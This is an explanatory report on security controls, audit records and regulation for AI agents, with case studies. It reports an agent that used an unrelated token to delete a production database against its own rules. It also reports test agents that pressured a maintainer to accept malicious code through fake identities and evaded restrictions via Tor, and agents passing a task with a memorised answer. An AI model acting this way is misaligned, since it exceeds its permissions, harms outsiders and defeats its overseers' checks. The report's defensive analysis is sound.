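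The original dates for these duties were 2 August 2026 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and 2 August 2027 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest, largely because the technical standards were late. Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states appear to have agreed on those later dates in May 2026. The original dates bind until an amendment is in force, so companies can confirm their deadline in the consolidated text of the Act. Breaches of the high-risk duties can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

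### HIPAA and a hospital's agents

The HIPAA Security Rule dates from 2003, but its wording fits AI agents well. It requires an organisation to have technical measures that "allow access only to those persons or software programs" to which it has granted access rights. A database permission that keeps a hospital's agent out of psychiatric notes is clearly a technical measure, but the hospital would struggle to say the same of an instruction in the system prompt.

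The HIPAA Security Rule lets hospitals use any security measures that reasonably and appropriately meet its standards. Some specifications, including encryption in transit, are "addressable", which means an organisation that finds one unreasonable can document why and adopt an equivalent alternative where that is reasonable. In January 2025 the US health department proposed removing most of this flexibility.

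The March 2026 healthcare paper *Caging the Agents* maps six kinds of agent risk to provisions of the rule:

| Risk | Provision |
|---|---|
| Exposed credentials | Access controls |
| Misuse of the ability to run commands | Access controls, management of access rights |
| Data sent to outside servers | Transmission security |
| Prompt injection | Access controls, security awareness and training |
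| Agents that query patient databases | Audit controls |
| Settings that drift apart across agents | Periodic evaluation |

Some of the table's pairings are weaker than they look. Transmission security protects data from interception as it crosses a network, so it would not stop a hijacked agent from sending a patient's record to a thief over an encrypted connection. The audit provision requires mechanisms that "record and examine activity", so a hospital could meet it with a perfect log of an agent reading every patient's file, without stopping the agent. The access control provision would require the hospital to stop the agent, which makes it the better match for both risks.

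The paper also cites the duty to notify patients within 60 days of an unauthorised disclosure, which applies after the controls have failed. It reports finding no published regulatory guidance on the security of autonomous agents in healthcare, so hospitals are applying a rule written for people and conventional software.

### What runtime records can prove

Where a law asks for records, the controls in the earlier sections produce most of them as a by-product.

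| Record | What it can establish | What it can't |
|---|---|---|
| Versioned rules | Which rule was in force at a given time, and who changed it | That the rule was the right one |
| Decision log | What the policy engine decided on each request it received | That every request reached it |
| Approval | That a particular account approved particular text | That anyone read the text |
| Test results | That the control stopped these attempts on that day | That it would stop different ones |

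If an auditor asks why the shop's agent paid a £2,400 refund in March, the decision log shows the request, the rule's version and the manager's approval. The auditor can load that version of the rule, resubmit the request and check that it produces the same decision. The auditor can't check the model's own choices this way. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a NIST workshop said AI incidents are hard for investigators to reproduce, because the system may produce different outputs under similar conditions. A fixed rule outside the model is therefore better evidence as well as a stronger control.

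The log has to survive tampering. One common method gives each record *r*ₙ a hash that also depends on the record before it:

*h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁ ‖ *r*ₙ),

where H is a hash function and ‖ joins the two pieces of text. Changing one old record changes every later hash. Someone who controls the whole log could still recalculate the chain, so the shop should regularly lodge the latest hash somewhere outside its own control. The agent should have no way to write to the log at all, which is one of NIST's October tenets.

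None of this detects a wrong rule. For example, Google's sample gateway would have allowed a refund of $10,149.00, and an auditor who checked only whether the gateway had followed its rules would have found no problem.

A decision log also can't show actions that bypassed the gateway. The best way to find them is to compare the log with a record that neither the agent nor the gateway controls. If the card processor paid 1,040 refunds in March and the gateway allowed 1,032, the company needs to explain the other eight. Staff may have paid them by hand, or the agent may have another route to the processor. No outside party keeps a similar record of customer details that leave inside DNS lookups, so for those the company has to rely on the design of its network rules and on negative tests.

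Sampling is a weak substitute for comparing all 1,040 refunds with their approvals, which a program can do. If an auditor checks 60 refunds at random and finds an approval for each, nearly 5% of all refunds could still lack one. Even if 5% did, a sample of 60 would miss them all about 4.6% of the time (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046).

Approval records are the easiest to overvalue. In its August post, NIST compares an agent's constant requests to "MFA bombing", in which an attacker sends so many login prompts that the victim eventually accepts one. NIST warns that when people click "allow" by reflex, approval undermines the accountability it is meant to provide. A log of a manager approving 200 refunds in ten minutes is good evidence that the manager clicked "allow", but not that they reviewed each refund.

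### Who owns the rules and the exceptions

The head of finance should set the shop's refund limit, because finance bears the loss. One engineer codes the limit and a second engineer reviews it. The platform team runs the gateway, and someone outside all these teams reads the logs. If one engineer can write the rule, approve it and edit the log, the records prove very little.

HIPAA requires each organisation it covers to name a security official responsible for its policies. The EU AI Act requires an organisation using a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority". Authority matters most when an agent is making money, because a junior employee who is allowed to watch the system but not to stop it does not provide a safeguard.

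Every rule needs exceptions, and they can make a control ineffective even while it remains in place. *Caging the Agents* lists this problem among the difficulties of egress control, since agents need temporary access to new destinations during development. If developers ask for five exceptions a week and each lasts 30 days, about 21 are open at any time, which one person can review. If none expires, 260 are open after a year, and the allowlist begins to resemble the 2,500 undocumented firewall rules that Simmonds found at AstraZeneca.

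One broad exception can do as much harm as hundreds of narrow ones. In May 2026 an agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car businesses, encountered mismatched credentials during a routine task and deleted a production database and its backups. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* reports that, according to the chief executive, the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without asking a user. Presumably somebody granted that permission to save time on harmless deletions.

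An exception to a policy is safer when it is written as a rule in the same repository as the others, with a named owner, a narrow scope and an expiry date that the policy engine enforces. A switch that turns off checks for one agent also turns off the log. Someone other than the requester should approve the exception. Emergencies need a faster route, but it can still record each use and end the engineer's access automatically after an hour.

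The owner should also count how often exceptions decide the outcome. If the shop paid 400 refunds above its limit last quarter and 300 went through under an exception for "regular customers", only 100 needed the manager's approval. The written limit never changed, so an auditor who read only the main rule would miss this.

### Should the law name the controls?

The argument for specific mandates is that companies have too little reason to pay for preventing harm that falls mostly on others. When a shop's agent leaks addresses, for example, the customers suffer most of the loss. Vague duties don't correct this well, because a company can call almost any filter "appropriate" until a court or regulator disagrees. If a rule requires default deny on outbound connections, an inspector can test compliance in an afternoon. David Soto, security chief at the vendor Trellix, told IT Brew that the government's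 efforts were "barely starting" and that it should amend existing rules to spell out what they mean for agents.

Opponents of mandating specific controls argue that the technology changes too quickly. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law told NIST that static frameworks will struggle to keep up with agents, and asked for "technology-neutral, and risk-based guidance". Accepted security practice can also prove mistaken. Many organisations long required staff to change their passwords every few months, but in 2017 NIST advised against routine changes because people respond by choosing weaker, predictable passwords. A law requiring the older practice would have taken years to undo. Specific mandates also cost a small shop proportionally more than a bank, and a company can satisfy them on paper, for example by buying an agent gateway and leaving it in audit-only mode.

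Buyers can impose requirements without waiting for a law. Greatwood wants federal contractors' proposals to show how the system limits an agent's authority as well as what the agent can do. Participants in the NIST workshop asked for stronger contract terms on vendors' responsibilities and notice of incidents. This helps an agency that can refuse a contract much more than a shop that accepts a software company's standard terms.

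A mandate could also specify what a control must achieve and let the company choose how. It might require that any payment, deletion or outside disclosure by an agent pass a check that the agent can't alter or avoid, and that the operator regularly demonstrate that the check blocks a forbidden request. A bank could comply with a policy engine and a full audit trail, and the shop with a refund tool that calculates the amount itself. An inspector could test both by requesting £10,000 on a £149 order. The company would still decide what the check blocks, and the law would do little about rules that depend on a fallible judgment, such as whether a summary identifies a customer.

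## What have these controls done in practice, and what do they cost?

Organisations that publish accounts of their agent controls are usually promoting a design or explaining an incident, so we can't tell from their accounts how common enforced controls are, though the accounts do show how much of a design can be missing from the running system.

### Nine agents at a healthcare company

*Caging the Agents* (Saikat Maiti, March 2026) describes nine agents in production at a healthcare technology company that serves large hospital networks. Each agent runs on OpenClaw in its own virtual machine. The abstract presents a four-layer defence that the company had "developed and deployed", with results from 90 days. The layers are gVisor sandboxes, credential proxies, an egress allowlist for each pod, and instructions that help the model tell trusted messages from untrusted ones.

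Later in the paper, Maiti says the first three layers were the goal of a move to Kubernetes that the company hadn't finished. In the meantime, the company had improved its virtual machines in three steps.

| | 3 February | 16 February | 9 March | Planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firewall | None | Blocks everything except remote login | Same, with logs of outgoing traffic | Kubernetes network policy |
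| Outgoing connections | Unrestricted | Unrestricted | DNS filtering | Allowlist for each pod |
| Stored credentials | In shell startup files | In files that only their owner can read | Same | Credential proxy |
| Isolation | None | None | Separate user accounts | gVisor |
| Hostile text | No defence | No defence | Written rules in the agents' instructions | Rules plus labels on untrusted content |

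The only limit on where the agents could send data was DNS filtering, which blocks lookups of certain domain names but doesn't stop a program that already has an IP address. The dated steps also cover only 36 days, from the first version of the machines to a security audit on 11 March.

The audit found four high-severity problems. One machine had 12 credentials in its shell startup file, including a GitHub token and a key for the company's model host. On two machines, any program could read the file that held all of the agent's credentials. A third machine had another model key in its startup file. The company fixed all four the same day. Two medium-severity entries, for loose credential files on two of these machines, remained open, and their numbering suggests they may cover four separate findings. The other six machines had nothing worse than low-severity problems.

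The 12 credentials were still in a startup file nearly a month after the second version of the machines had supposedly moved them out. Presumably, the new version didn't change machines that were already running. The repair may also have been incomplete, because the company removed the keys from the startup files but saved backups of those files. Unless it also replaced the keys, anyone who had copied them could still use them.

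Maiti reports that the four layers cover nine of eleven cases from an earlier study, in which researchers spent two weeks trying to manipulate OpenClaw agents. This mapping is untested, since nobody repeated the attacks against the company's agents. In one of the nine cases, two agents helped each other with a technical problem, which needs no defence. The defences in two of the other eight depend entirely on the written instructions, which Maiti considers the most fragile layer. The defences in the remaining six depend at least partly on sandboxes or allowlists that the company hadn't installed.

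Some of Maiti's pairings of attacks with defences are also optimistic. In one case, an impostor got an agent to send a libellous message to its whole mailing list. Maiti counts the egress allowlist as the defence because it would block outgoing mail, but the planned allowlist for operations agents includes Slack and Telegram, so the agent could post the same message there.

The auditor, named Tony, was also an OpenClaw agent. It could log in to all nine machines and change settings for the company's cloud audit logs. Maiti worries that this makes Tony the most valuable target, because an attacker who hijacked it could get into every other agent's machine. The company limited Tony's cloud account to managing the agents, and it keeps a log of Tony's actions that Tony can't edit. The log would help investigators after an attack but wouldn't stop a hijacked Tony from reading everyone's credentials.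 Maiti suggests using ordinary scanning software, or having one system find problems and another fix them. Searching files for exposed keys doesn't need a language model, so ordinary software seems better for most of Tony's job.

### Cisco's list of what it hasn't tested

Cisco (2026) is more open about the gaps in its own design. Its August case study describes a laboratory in Atlanta with two Kubernetes clusters, built largely from the company's own products. One cluster runs a system that answers questions from company documents. The other runs AI Defense, Cisco's prompt firewall, and the models it uses to classify text. This separation keeps the filter from taking GPU capacity from users, but the firewall cluster occupies two of the laboratory's four GPU machines. A larger installation might need a smaller share for filtering.

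The design has five nested boundaries: the company's edge, the perimeter around the AI systems, the cluster, the namespace and the pod. Cisco writes that a compromised pod would have to cross all five to send data to the internet. However, the outer two aren't in force, because the firewall is installed but not configured and traffic takes a temporary route around it. The state of the other controls varies.

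| Control | What Cisco tested | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt filter | It blocked a sample injection and allowed a harmless prompt | Attacks spread over several messages, which this setup can't test |
| Sensitive-data filter | It handled text shaped like a US Social Security number | It missed text shaped like an API key and a password |
| Default deny between namespaces | Cisco installed the rules | Negative tests |
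| Killing forbidden processes in the kernel | Cisco demonstrated it in the laboratory | Formal evidence |
| Recovery from failures | Nothing | Tests that stop a machine, a pod or a network link |

Cisco traced the missed API key to the filter's list of detectors, which covered personal data but not secrets. The policy was switched on and worked for other data, so nobody would have noticed the gap without testing for it. The filter tests each used only a few examples, so they don't provide error rates.

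AI Defense also leaves a gap in any system that retrieves documents. It checks the user's question at the gateway, before the system adds the retrieved documents, so a poisoned document reaches the model unchecked. This allows indirect prompt injection, with only the filter on replies left to stop it. Cisco plans to address the gap later.

Two tests of default deny are still pending. In one, a pod in a new namespace tries to reach a model server before any rule allows it. In the other, a tester tries to move from one workload to another. Until it has this evidence, Cisco argues that its layers still provide defence in depth "by design".

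The missing failure tests matter for security as well as reliability, because the case study doesn't establish whether the gateway fails open or closed if AI Defense stops responding. Cisco describes the build as validated in the laboratory but not fully hardened for production, and the appendix gives the status of each control. The summary describes the layered controls as "deployed", so a buyer who read only that would get a more favorable impression.

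### What limits cost a coding agent

Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, measured how much work agents lose when the limits are in force. The researchers, from the company Accomplish AI, used Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks in which an agent works at a command line to build software, repair a system or analyse data. They tested 12 agents, each a model paired with the program that runs it, such as Claude Code for Anthropic's models. Every agent tried every task three times at each of three levels:

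- **No limits.** The agent has administrator rights, can change any file and can reach any website.
- **Ordinary user.** The agent loses its administrator rights, but its files and network stay open.
- **All limits.** The agent is an ordinary user with no way to regain privileges. It can write only to its working folder and a few temporary ones, and can reach only 205 listed domains.

The researchers adapted the list from the default allowlist for the web version of Claude Code and didn't add sites that particular tasks needed. Linux enforces the limits, and nobody tells the agent about them, so it just receives errors such as "read-only file system". Before each run, probes attempt the forbidden actions, and the run starts only if every probe gets the expected result. Cisco still has to run negative tests of this kind.

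The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded, and how much more the agent's model use cost with all limits than with none.

| Model | No limits | Ordinary user | All limits | Rise in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.9% | 72.3% | 74.2% | 29% |
| Grok 4.5 | 82.0% | 73.0% | 74.9% | 167% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 79.0% | 65.2% | 63.3% | 23% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 79.0% | 65.9% | 67.8% | 19% |
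| Claude Opus 5 | 77.5% | 68.2% | 65.2% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.9% | 62.9% | 63.3% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.4% | 60.3% | 55.1% | 21% |
| GLM-5.2 | 73.4% | 59.6% | 55.8% | 31% |
| Kimi K3 | 72.3% | 60.3% | 54.7% | 47% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.9% | 56.6% | 53.9% | 16% |
| MiniMax M3 | 59.6% | 46.8% | 44.2% | 36% |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 56.9% | 45.3% | 40.4% | 34% |
| Average | 73.7% | 61.4% | 59.4% | 41% |

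Removing administrator rights lowered scores by 12 percentage points on average, and adding all the other limits lowered them by only two more. A company that already runs its agents as ordinary users might therefore add a network allowlist and read-only system files with little further loss in performance. Four models scored slightly higher with all the limits than as ordinary users, but this is probably chance, since they had only three attempts per task.

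The cost of a solved task combines both kinds of loss. For Claude Fable 5 it rose 38%, from about $4.50 to $6.22, the smallest percentage increase. For Grok 4.5 it almost tripled, from 63 cents to $1.85, although Grok lost the fewest successes. Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are nearly equal in both success and price on an unrestricted benchmark. With all limits on, they still solve about the same number of tasks, but Grok costs twice as much, a difference that a company would miss if it compared them only on the unrestricted benchmark.

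The controls made seven tasks impossible. Six require the agent to write to protected system folders, for example to install a program where only an administrator can put it. The seventh requires a file from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data that wasn't on the allowlist. Even so, 13 attempts at that task passed because the agent submitted the exact number the test expected. In one, the download had failed and the agent never did the calculation, so the answer probably came from its training data.

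Five more tasks had tests that were too strict. In one, the agent has to build SQLite, a database program, and make it available. Without administrator rights, agents built it in their working folder, and they all failed because the test checked only the folders an administrator would normally use. After Davidovich and colleagues made the test check the working folder too, 81% of attempts passed. With the five tests repaired and the seven impossible tasks left out, success fell from 72.5% with no limits to 65.1% with all limits in place, about half the loss in the table. A company could see similar false failures if its test scripts assume that software is in the usual system folders.

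The agents rarely gave up. The extra failures were mostly attempts that ran out of time, which rose from 12.0% to 16.4%, and attempts that finished with wrong work, which rose from 12.8% to 15.5%. To find the source of the added cost, the researchers ran GPT-5.6 Luna 100 times under each condition on each of two tasks. The typical cost roughly tripled on both. The success rate stayed at about 84% on one task and fell from 90% to 29% on the other. Nearly all the added cost came from workarounds, such as building tools from source code after the agent couldn't install them normally. Failed attempts cost about as much as successful ones.

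The researchers could predict where agents' success rate would fall before running any agent, by replaying each task's reference solution with all limits on. The solution still worked for 50 tasks, and on those the agents' success rate hardly changed, from 73.8% to 71.8%. Another 32 tasks needed a new solution that respected the limits, and on those the rate fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. A company could do the same with its existing build scripts, running them under the proposed rules and fixing any that fail.

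Refusals were common even though nobody was attacking. In about a third of the attempts with complete records, the system refused at least one action. Attempts that hit the network block had 10.5 refused connections on average, and one had 171. Some of these were probably package installers that retry automatically. Podala Narasimha recommends a circuit breaker that suspends an agent after a run of refused calls, but this would stop a lot of legitimate work unless it counted repeated requests to the same address only once.

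Safety classifiers run by OpenAI and Anthropic, which the researchers hadn't installed, also interrupted 98 of the 9,612 attempts in the test and ended 73 of them. The interruptions all occurred on 16 tasks, many with a security theme and one involving protein design. They were no more frequent with all limits on, and they lowered any one agent's success rate by at most about two percentage points.

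Davidovich and colleagues measured how much the limits reduced performance, but not how much protection they gave. The 205 allowed domains include GitHub and every address under Amazon's cloud domain, where anyone can open an account and receive files. The file limits stop the agent from changing the system but not from reading it. A hijacked agent could therefore read a password and upload it to an attacker's account without breaking a rule. A list strict enough to prevent that would probably reduce performance by more than two points.

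### PocketOS and the forgotten token

The agent that deleted PocketOS's production database used a credential whose owner thought it had much narrower permissions. AI Incident Database's *Railway API* dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. The agent, Cursor's coding tool running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in staging, a copy of the system for testing changes, when it encountered a credential mismatch. It decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company, but that volume held the live data.

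The founder, Jer Crane, described what happened next in a post reported in Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing*. The agent looked for a Railway token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. The token was meant for adding and removing web domains, but it gave access to everything in the account. Crane says Railway gave no warning of this when it issued the token. The deletion took nine seconds.

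The agent had written rules, and when Crane asked for an explanation, it quoted an instruction never to run destructive or irreversible git commands unless the user asked. Git tracks versions of code, so the rule didn't strictly apply to a storage volume, but the agent admitted that it had broken its principles. An explanation that a model writes afterwards is weak evidence of what caused the action, but the rule didn't prevent the action.

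Mahmoud Abdelwahab, who works at Railway, gives the company's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He writes that authentication was the only check in force, and the request passed it. Railway offered tokens limited to one workspace or one project, but Abdelwahab concedes that the steps for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. People who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to change their minds, while the same request through the API took effect at once. The deletion also made the backups appear to be gone, although Railway later recovered all the data.

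Several of the controls in earlier sections would have helped. With a credential proxy, there would have been no token on the disk to find. A token limited to the staging project couldn't have deleted the live volume. An egress allowlist probably wouldn't have helped, because a company hosted on Railway has to let its tools reach Railway.

Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to its API. The delay is a good control because it doesn't depend on judging whether a request is sensible or who sent it. It works only for actions that can be undone during the delay, so it would do nothing about a sent email or a leaked record.

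### A government test with the internet left on

In July 2026, agents in a test run by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) acted against outsiders even though the sandbox worked as intended. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test of seven models on a simulated network, where each agent had to solve a security challenge. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the model makers' misuse filters to measure what the models could do.

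In 10 of the 122 runs, agents acted against real people and organisations in ways the test didn't call for. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code to a public software project on GitHub and created false identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI's investigation found no resulting harm.

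| Control | State during the test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual machines separating agents from AISI's systems | Enforced | No agent tried to break out |
| Limits on internet destinations | Off by choice | Agents reached GitHub and a file-transfer service |
| Model makers' misuse filters | Off by choice | They blocked nothing |
| Instructions not to target outsiders | Never written | The agents had no such rule to follow or break |
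| Monitoring designed for the test | None | General network monitoring raised the alarm |

The actions began on 25 July. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and AISI stopped every run within an hour. The agent had used Tor to get around some of GitHub's restrictions. An agent that had used only ordinary connections might have gone unnoticed for longer.

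Restricting destinations would have stopped only some of this. The 205-domain list in *Permission Denied* would have blocked the Tor connections, but it allows GitHub, so the malicious proposal could still have gone through. To prevent that, an operator would need a proxy that lets agents download code but refuses requests that create accounts or submit changes.

AISI also found that, in several runs, a mistake in its prompt had made the challenge seem impossible to solve within the rules, which may have pushed the agents towards other routes. But some agents with correct instructions behaved the same way. AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and admits it didn't review that decision quickly enough as the models improved. It now requires a reason for each grant of internet access and is adding network limits to these tests, along with monitoring that can block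 an action while a test runs.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta also reported that agents had reached outside systems during tests in 2026. Ciaran Martin, who founded the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the failures differed but all involved a lack of monitoring.

### When the gateway is the way in

An attacker who breaks into a gateway gains more than one who hijacks a single agent, because the gateway usually holds the keys for many services. In the spring of 2026, attackers targeted LiteLLM, an open-source gateway, in two separate ways. LiteLLM lets a company reach many providers' models through one address and stores the keys for them. Cisco's laboratory uses LiteLLM as the shared gateway where AI Defense inspects prompts.

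In the first attack, on 24 March, somebody published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. The code searched each machine for cloud credentials, database passwords, Kubernetes tokens and other secrets, then sent them to an address that imitated LiteLLM's own, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). FutureSearch (2026), the company that first reported the package to PyPI, found that the code also spread to Kubernetes clusters.

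LiteLLM's developers believe the attacker got in through Trivy, a vulnerability scanner they used when building the software. If so, the attacker used a security tool to compromise the gateway, which then provided a route into its users' systems.

The developers put the exposure at about 40 minutes, but advise anyone who installed LiteLLM during a window of more than five hours that day to check their systems. Some companies may have installed it without choosing to, because other agent software installs it automatically. People who ran the official container image were safe because it specifies the exact version of each component, while those who installed the latest version received the malicious one. An egress allowlist on the affected machines would have kept the stolen data from reaching the false address, but would not have stopped the attack from spreading inside a cluster.

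The second problem was a flaw in LiteLLM's own code. According to *CVE-2026-42208 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), the gateway checked each caller's key by inserting it directly into a database command. This allowed SQL injection, which a parameterised query would have prevented. Someone with no account could read the gateway's database, and perhaps change it, and so gain access to the credentials the gateway managed.

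ThaiCERT's *SQL Injection Vulnerability Found in LiteLLM* (2026) cites the security company Sysdig, which saw attempts to exploit the flaw about 36 hours after it became public. On 8 May, CISA added the flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities and set a deadline of 11 May to fix it or stop using the product.

The flaw affected every version from 1.81.16 up to, but not including, 1.83.7. That range includes 1.82.6, the last version before the poisoned ones, and 1.83.0, the clean version the developers released afterwards. A company that had followed the March advice exactly was still open to the second attack until it updated again.

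Companies can limit the damage by assuming an attacker may take over the gateway. They can give it its own egress allowlist, keep it off the public internet, and run separate gateways so that the one for customer support doesn't hold the finance team's keys. Anderson's requirement that a monitor be small enough to verify also applies to gateways. LiteLLM combines the access check, the stored credentials and the connections to many model providers in one program, so a mistake in a single database query exposed all of them.
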